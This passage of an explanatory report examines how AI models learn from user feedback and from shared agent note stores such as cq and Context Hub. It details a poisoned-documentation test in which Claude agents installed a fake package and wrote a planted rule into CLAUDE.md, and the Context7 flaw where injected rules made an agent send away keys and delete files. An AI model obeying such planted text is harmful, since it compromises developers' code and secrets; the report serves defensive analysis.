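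Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Copies trained only on real successes also fell, from 23 to 13 per cent, so misplaced thanks explain at most part of the decline. With only three copies in each group, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be chance. The difference was much clearer on the airline tasks, where the copies trained only on real successes finished at 35 per cent and the others at 2 per cent.

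The second model misread polite messages even when users knew the result. In a simulated shop, it gave full marks to the message "thank you so much for trying to help me!" from a customer who left with nothing. Three of five shopping models almost stopped buying anything after training on one to three such messages. Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether a message judges the result, which reduced these misreadings from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. For two weeks, four of the five models then did nearly as well as those trained on real outcomes. By day 60 they had lost most of their gains, perhaps because so few messages contained a clear verdict that they had only about two examples a day to learn from.

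Composer learns from far more data than these models, so a few polite messages could not ruin it. But more data doesn't help when most users make the same mistake. If replacing a sensor clears E-41 only because the work moved the cable, the technician may thank the assistant and then see the fault return a month later. By then, a model updated every five hours could have counted her thanks as a success and gone through 144 updates.

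A better reward would be based on the eventual outcome. Kongsilp suggests learning from later events such as returned goods and cancelled bookings. For pumps, the equivalent would be a second work order for the same fault. Waiting for the outcome makes it harder to tell which advice caused it, a problem that Dong and colleagues also expect with programming jobs that last for weeks. It also means training on old data, which Cursor built its cycle to avoid. An operator could keep the fast cycle for matters that users can judge at once, such as speed and wording, and leave diagnoses to validators.

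### More cautious and less cautious systems

Meta is more careful than Cursor about using people's behaviour directly as a reward. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions often reflected the topic, or the user's mood in earlier messages, instead of the quality of the reply. Meta therefore used them only to help choose example answers for training, and based the main reward on trained annotators' judgments.

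Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between 2024 and 2025 increased engagement. Meta's reward model scored the exception, version 12, higher than its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from real users, the highest rate of any version, but the amount people engaged with it fell by 2.9 per cent. Training had fitted the model to the reward model's scores instead of to what users liked. Meta now treats a rate above 65 per cent as a warning, and later versions that stayed below it did better. Engagement is itself a doubtful goal, though, as ChatGPT's flattering update showed.

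Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* describes a research system that updates an assistant's weights while people are using it, based on their replies and the results of the assistant's actions. LinkedIn revises its support assistant's prompts instead of changing its weights.

### What users can refuse

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the services that collect conversations to improve their answers, and explains how to opt out.

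The ChatGPT setting that controls training on conversations is called "Improve the model for everyone", which mentions neither training nor conversations. Users can opt out by turning it off or by sending a request through OpenAI's privacy portal, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). Neither method affects data that OpenAI has already used. In a September 2026 discussion thread, some users reported that the setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, while several in the European Union said that theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects people's choices, and the thread can't show how common the problem is.

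In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. If they agree, it keeps their data for five years, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic's *Data policies* add that the choice also covers its coding assistant, Claude Code, and applies only to new chats and old chats that users resume.

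According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and actions in the editor unless the customer turns on Privacy Mode. ConductAtlas' *AI Training Data Opt-In (Inputs and Suggestions)* summarises Cursor's separate privacy policy differently, saying that Cursor doesn't train on what people type unless they opt in, report the content as feedback, or trigger a security review. It isn't obvious whether leaving Privacy Mode off counts as opting in.

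Users may also have to opt out more than once. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, stores its detailed data-sharing settings separately on each device, so people with non-commercial licences who opt out must do so again on every new machine.

When models are retrained quickly, users have less time to opt out of training. Someone who turns on Privacy Mode the morning after a session may be too late to stop the model from being trained on that session. Meta removes identifying details before its annotators or training software receive a conversation, which protects people's privacy but doesn't let them refuse to have the conversation used.

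Businesses get stronger protection than individuals. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, Anthropic's consumer setting doesn't apply to commercial plans, and DeleteMe reports that Cursor turns on Privacy Mode by default for team and enterprise accounts. So the models companies pay for may learn mostly from individual users. A factory on a business plan can keep its fault records private, but then the shared model won't be trained on what its technicians discover about E-41.

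## Coding agents share notes with one another, 2026

Developers can keep a coding assistant up to date by retraining its model every few hours, but a written note takes less compute and works from the next session. Coding agents such as Cursor's Composer, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often fail several times before something works, and most forget all of it when the session ends. In early 2026, two projects, cq and Context Hub, began building stores of lessons for these agents. Before the end of March, a critic had tested the effect of one false document in such a store.

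### Agents that start from nothing

*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) sets out the plan for cq. Peter Wilson works at Mozilla.ai, an AI company started by the makers of the Firefox browser. He argues that agents all over the world keep rediscovering the same faults, which wastes electricity and the tokens that customers pay for. In a hypothetical example of what he hopes cq will do, an agent finds a note about a payment service and avoids three or four failed attempts, saving about 12,000 tokens and four minutes.

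Old training data makes the forgetting worse. In *Context for Coding Agents*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write code that used an OpenAI model. Claude chose an older API (the set of commands through which one program uses another) over the one that OpenAI recommends. The newer API was a year old, but Claude's training data contained far more examples of the older one. An agent that doesn't keep notes will repeat this mistake in every session until someone trains a new model.

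Developers were already writing notes for their agents by hand. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, in which a team can put standing instructions for its project. Ng often wrote documentation for his agents himself. In announcing its project *cq*, Mozilla.ai wrote that updating such files and hoping agents obey them "only gets you so far". To explain why agents need their own Stack Overflow, it compared language models to spiders that eat their mother, because the models learned from Stack Overflow's answers and then drew away the people who wrote them.

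### How a lesson becomes a cq note

Mozilla.ai released cq in late March 2026. Its instructions tell an agent to search for notes before it starts unfamiliar work and again before it retries after an error. According to cq's *Introduction*, the main operations are:

- `query`, which searches the notes
- `propose`, which submits a new one
- `confirm`, which endorses a note that proved correct
- `flag`, which marks a note as wrong or out of date

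The project's standard example concerns Stripe, a payment company. When a program sends too many requests, Stripe's server may reply with code 200, which normally means success, and put the error in the body of the reply. An agent that has read a note about this can check the body from the start. In *A Stack Overflow for Agents*, a recorded talk, Wilson demonstrates how a note is saved: an agent uses an outdated version of a GitHub Action (a ready-made step for building or testing software), and cq stores the correction for later sessions.

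Agents may miss a useful lesson while they are working on a fault. A developer can therefore ask for a review at the end of a session. The agent goes over its failed attempts and suggests notes, which the developer approves or rejects. Before submitting each approved note, the agent searches for an existing one on the same point.

Each note contains a summary, a fuller explanation and an action to take. According to *Architecture*, cq's technical description, each note also has a provenance record, which names the person who approved each step towards a wider audience. A new note starts with a confidence of 0.5. In an early version of cq, each confirmation added 0.1 and each flag subtracted 0.15. A note can also lose confidence if nobody confirms it for 90 days. This helps clear out advice about old software, but a correct note about a rare fault may lose confidence too.

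Local notes stay with one agent or machine, organisation notes serve a company's agents, and public notes are for everyone. A person has to approve a note before it moves up a level. Under the plan for the public level, reviewers would also remove details of the company that contributed the note.

Removing those details can make a true note false. In another of Wilson's invented cases, a finance company's agents learn that an internal service needs 15 seconds to respond during large jobs, though its documentation allows only five. Twelve agents confirm this. To publish the lesson, an agent removes the service's name and rewrites the note to say that internal services may need three times their documented limit during large jobs. Nobody has tested that advice on any other service, and the twelve confirmations support only the original note. Dropping "with the unsealed connector" from the E-41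 entry was a similar change, but here removing the detail is a planned step.

The reviewers can do little to catch such errors. Wilson accepts that they can judge whether a note looks correct, general and safe, but can't recreate the conditions in which the agent made its discovery. He compares this to the standard for human contributions on Stack Overflow or Wikipedia. Xerox's validators had an advantage over both, because they could question the technician who wrote a tip. An agent usually no longer has access to the session by the time anyone reviews its note.

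### What was running by late 2026

Mozilla.ai's design documents for cq often describe planned features in the present tense, which makes the software sound more complete than it is. By late 2026 it was still below version 1 and carried a warning that updates might break existing installations.

| Part of cq | Running | Planned, or described only in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Stored on the user's machine or on Mozilla.ai's server | Proofs that a lesson is valid without revealing its details |
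| Organisation notes | Shared through a server that the organisation runs itself | Separate spaces for organisations on Mozilla.ai's server |
| Public notes | A collection chosen by Mozilla.ai, which any agent can read | Nominations from outsiders, with review |
| Contributors' identity | Sign-in through GitHub or Google on Mozilla.ai's server | Identities that work across platforms, and reputation scores |

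*cq exchange*, which announced the hosted server, acknowledges that people outside Mozilla.ai could not yet nominate notes for the public collection. This is the main gap, and it means that the sample note in cq's documentation, with 847 confirmations from 312 organisations, is an illustration. The announcement also reports that the project had gone from two stars to more than 1,100 on GitHub, the code-sharing site. People use stars as bookmarks, so the count measures interest, not whether agents made fewer mistakes.

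Human review is also a weaker check on the hosted server than it would be in a public collection, because users sign in and accept or reject notes proposed by their own agents. That is reasonable for private notes, since a mistake mostly harms the person who approved it. For wider sharing, Wilson's proposal rules out reviewing one's own contributions.

### Context Hub's documents, private notes and votes

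Ng and a colleague built Context Hub over a weekend to give agents up-to-date documentation. The project had 10,636 stars on 20 March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* record, and soon held more than 1,000 documents.

Anyone can write a document and submit it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the collection or reject. Agents search the collection and fetch what they need. If an agent discovers something that a document leaves out, it can give feedback or add an annotation, which Context Hub's *Feedback and Annotations* keeps separate.

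An annotation is a private note stored on the developer's machine. The software adds it to the end of a document whenever the agent fetches that document again. It resembles the notes that Xerox's technicians wrote in their own manuals. Each document can have only one annotation, and a new one replaces the old. An agent that saves a lesson about Stripe's error codes could erase last week's lesson about payment notifications, unless it copies the earlier text into the new note.

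An agent can vote a document up or down and add a label such as "outdated" or "wrong-examples". The votes go to the maintainers, who investigate them and can correct the document for everybody if enough votes point to a problem. A vote doesn't change anyone's answers by itself.

When Ng launched Context Hub, he wrote that he planned to let agents share their discoveries directly, which they couldn't yet do. The following week, in *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work*, he asked whether coding agents should have their own Stack Overflow. Mozilla.ai had started work on cq at the beginning of March and took his question as encouragement.

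Finding the right document can also be a problem. On freeCodeCamp, a developer describes building a similar collection and searching it with the short, untidy phrases that programmers use. A search for "signin" missed the guide to login pages, and one for "rrf" found nothing, although a reference file had that name. The original search put the right document first for a third of the test queries, and a version with extra ranking steps did so for all of them. The developer had chosen the queries to expose these failures and kept the set small, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either version works in ordinary use.

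### Shmueli's 240 runs

In March 2026 Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if Context Hub contained a poisoned document, and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. LAP is his competing product, which builds documentation from companies' official specifications and takes no contributions from the public. He acknowledges that he had a commercial reason to find fault with Context Hub.

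He wrote two guides, one for Stripe and one for Plaid, a less familiar service that connects programs to bank accounts. In each, he told the agent to install an extra package that didn't exist. He put the package in the installation commands and sample code, and asked the agent to add it to CLAUDE.md as a project rule. In the Stripe guide, he presented this as a requirement of the card industry's security standard.

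Shmueli served the guides from his own disk through Context Hub's software and never uploaded them. To an agent, they look the same as uploaded guides. Three of Anthropic's models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, then tried to set up each service. He ran each model ten times per guide at each of four effort levels, with a fresh project every time, for 120 runs per guide and 240 in all. A script searched the resulting files for the fake package's name.

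| Runs out of 40 | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plaid guide** | | | |
| Added the package to the project | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Added it to CLAUDE.md | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| **Stripe guide** | | | |
| Added the package to the project | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Added it to CLAUDE.md | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Warned the developer | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku was fooled every time and never mentioned anything odd. Sonnet sometimes warned about the package and then added it anyway, so a warning in an agent's reply doesn't prove that the files are safe. Opus never added the package to the program, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it wrote the rule into CLAUDE.md. Raising the effort setting didn't reliably prevent this, since Opus wrote the rule in one of ten runs at the lowest setting and four of ten at the highest.

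The difference between the two services is harder to interpret. Shmueli suggests that Opus was more suspicious of the Plaid guide because it was less familiar with Plaid, but he also notes that the two guides differed in structure, which could explain the result too.

The agent had instructions to always use Context Hub and follow the setup steps in the documentation, which favored the attacker. Many developers would give similar instructions, since Context Hub is of little use to an agent that ignores it, but an agent reminded to check unfamiliar packages might have done better. Anthropic has also released newer Claude models since March 2026. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do now. The test is better evidence that Context Hub's software delivered the poisoned text unchanged, which doesn't depend on the model.

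### Would the maintainers have merged it?

Because the guides never left Shmueli's machine, the test can't show whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted them. He argues they probably would have. He writes that documentation was often merged within hours and that some core members merged their own, while three proposed security fixes went unreviewed.

Fast merging and a high acceptance rate could result from either careless review or good submissions. A maintainer can read a short, well-written guide in a few minutes, and a company that documents its own API has good reason to get it right. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many bad submissions the maintainers received and how many of those they merged. Shmueli found no sign of automated scanning, but SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* quotes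 him as saying, "I can't say for certain what happens internally".

Shmueli gives more specific evidence about the response to security reports. Someone filed a detailed report on 12 March, and the project assigned it to a core member, who had not publicly acknowledged it when Shmueli wrote. He also says that Context Hub had no security policy file. Ecosyste.ms lists one in data from 20 March, the day his audit began, so he may have been wrong or the file may have been very new.

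DepScope's *@aisuite/chub* lists a later version of the software, 0.1.4, but doesn't describe what changed from the 0.1.3 that Shmueli tested, so the new version isn't evidence of a fix. In May an automated audit on skills.sh's *context-hub* (2026) still gave a low-level alert about a set of instructions for using Context Hub, because they told the agent to treat outside text as authoritative. The audit found no clear evidence of malware, and its alert doesn't show that the collection ever held a poisoned document.

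Context7, a rival, had a similar flaw a month earlier. Attackers could put commands in the custom rules that Context7 delivered along with a library's documentation. When researchers demonstrated the attack, the agent looked for files of passwords and keys, sent their contents away and then deleted local files as a supposed clean-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the researchers disclosed the flaw on 18 February. Upstash, which makes Context7, began work the next day and released a fix on 23 February.

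### How a bad note outlives its source

Deleting a planted Reddit post eventually removes it from live searches, but a rule copied from a guide into CLAUDE.md would remain there even if Context Hub deleted the guide the same afternoon. The agent reads the rule at the start of the next session as an instruction from the project's owners, with no sign that it came from a stranger's guide. Developers normally save CLAUDE.md with the rest of the project, so colleagues who copy the project get the rule too.

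Shmueli describes this spread as proven, but his runs measured only the first step. He reset the project after each run and reports no test in which a later session read the planted rule and obeyed it. Agents generally follow such files, so some later sessions would probably obey the rule. How often they would is unknown, and a model as cautious as Opus might flag the rule when a later session reads it.

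Private notes can preserve a mistake in the same way. Suppose an agent reads the poisoned Stripe guide and saves an annotation about the extra package, and the maintainers then correct the guide. The next time the agent fetches the guide, the software appends the old annotation to the corrected text, so the agent reads the false advice last.

Ding and colleagues, who warned of planted entries in agents' memories, found that few of the works they surveyed offered a way to roll back changes. Software projects are better off because developers keep a history of every file and can restore an old version of CLAUDE.md. But they still have to find the false line and any private notes that repeat it.

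An operator can check a note when an agent proposes it, when a person promotes it and when another agent retrieves it. *Architecture* includes all three checks in cq's design. Software would look for personal data and hidden commands in new proposals, apply stricter tests before promotion, and warn agents about disputed or ageing notes. LAP recommends that Context Hub scan submissions for commands and for packages it can't verify, and require contributors to prove they represent the company whose API they document. A scan for missing packages would have caught Shmueli's guides, but would miss a guide if the attacker had already published a real package under the name it used.

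Popularity is a weak substitute for such checks. The researchers who found Context7's flaw warned that attackers can manipulate download rankings, trust scores and GitHub reputations. Some systems make contributors put down a deposit that they lose if a note proves false, but Wilson worries that a large company could afford to lose many deposits to spread notes recommending its own product.

The simplest protection is for a person to approve every change to an agent's standing instructions. Opus's results suggest reviewing instruction files separately from code. Opus kept the fake package out of the program in all 80 runs but changed CLAUDE.md in 15 of them, and a developer who checked only the code and the list of packages would have missed those changes. Recording the source of each rule beside it would also help, because the developer could then find every rule that depended on a source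 that later proved false.

### What a confirmation is worth

According to the announcement of cq, "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." Whether this works depends on how independent the confirmations are of one another.

Suppose a check passes 10 per cent of false notes. Three independent checks would all pass a false note only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 per cent. But if the second and third checks merely repeat the first one's judgment, they stop nothing, and 10 per cent of false notes still get through. Most real checks are somewhere in between. If the three amount to a single judgment for a share *s* of false notes, and are independent for the rest, then:

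false notes passed = 0.1s + 0.001(1 − s)

| Share judged identically (s) | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False notes that pass all three | 0.1% | 1.09% | 5.05% | 10% |

If the checks automatically give the same result on even one false note in ten, about eleven times as many false notes get through as when the checks are fully independent.

How much an agent should believe a note depends on whether its confirmations are independent. Suppose a note is as likely to be true as false, and each check passes 90 per cent of true notes and 10 per cent of false ones. After one confirmation, the chance that the note is true is 90 per cent. Three independent confirmations raise this to 99.9 per cent, but three copies of one judgment leave it at 90. In the early version of cq, the note's score would have gone from 0.5 to 0.8 in both cases. The score was never meant as an exact probability,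 but an agent can't tell from it alone whether a note has been confirmed independently or one judgment has been repeated.

Agents that run the same model often behave almost identically. Haiku followed Shmueli's guides in 80 out of 80 runs, so asking another Haiku agent for a second opinion would have been pointless. Sonnet added the Stripe package in 14 of 40 runs. At that rate, three runs would all add it only about 4 per cent of the time, and disagreement among them would alert someone. Repeating a check with the same model helps catch errors the model makes only some of the time, but not the errors it makes consistently, where a check matters most.

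In Mozilla.ai's design for cq, confirmations from three agents at three organisations carry more weight than 800 confirmations from agents at two. The three organisations may all use the same model, though. An agent that retrieves a note can see how many confirmations came from each model family, but this breakdown doesn't lower the note's stored score, so the agent has to work out what the overlap means. The design also includes an AI reviewer to help assess notes for promotion, so one model could propose a note, recommend it for approval and later confirm it.

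Using models from different companies reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because the companies train them on much of the same public text. If most examples on the web use an old OpenAI command, models from several companies may all use it too, and their agreement adds little evidence that the command is correct.

Another difficulty with cq is that sharing a note prevents the independent discoveries that would show whether it is right. In Wilson's best example, three companies separately learn that payment services may send the same notification more than once, and a reviewer combines their notes into one general rule. Their agreement is good evidence for the rule because each company made the discovery without having read the others' notes. Once the rule is in the collection, though, agents find it before they start work, so later confirmations come from agents that already expected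 it to be true.

An operator could recover some of this evidence by hiding each note from a few agents, as Hazoom and colleagues hid their support entries from a fifth of users. If agents without the note kept reaching the same conclusion as the note, it would deserve more trust. Those agents would waste some time, but that is a small loss for a note that thousands of others rely on.

What an agent did before confirming a note matters more than which model it runs. If it sent Stripe too many requests and received code 200, the answer came from Stripe's server, and a second agent running the same model could usefully repeat the test after an update. An agent that only read the note and found it plausible added only its model's opinion. The sample note in cq's documentation has fields for the number of confirmations, the organisations and the dates, but none for how anyone checked. A short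 description of the test would let later readers ignore confirmations made without testing.

Another weakness is that agents can confirm a note before its fix fails. A confirmation adds 0.1 to the note's score and a flag subtracts 0.15, so the score rises on average when more than 60 per cent of judgments are confirmations. Suppose replacing the sensor clears E-41 for a few days in seven cases out of ten, because the work moves the cable. "Replace the sensor" would gain an average of 0.025 per judgment and climb from 0.5 to full confidence after about 20 judgments. When the faults returned, the agents that had confirmed the note would not remember doing so. A later agent would have to connect the new fault with the old advice and flag the note.

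A confirmation also covers only what the agent checked. Suppose an attacker publishes a real package that handles Stripe payments well and also copies the developer's passwords. Agents running ten unrelated models could independently install it, see the payments go through and honestly confirm the note that recommends it, without any of them checking for password theft.
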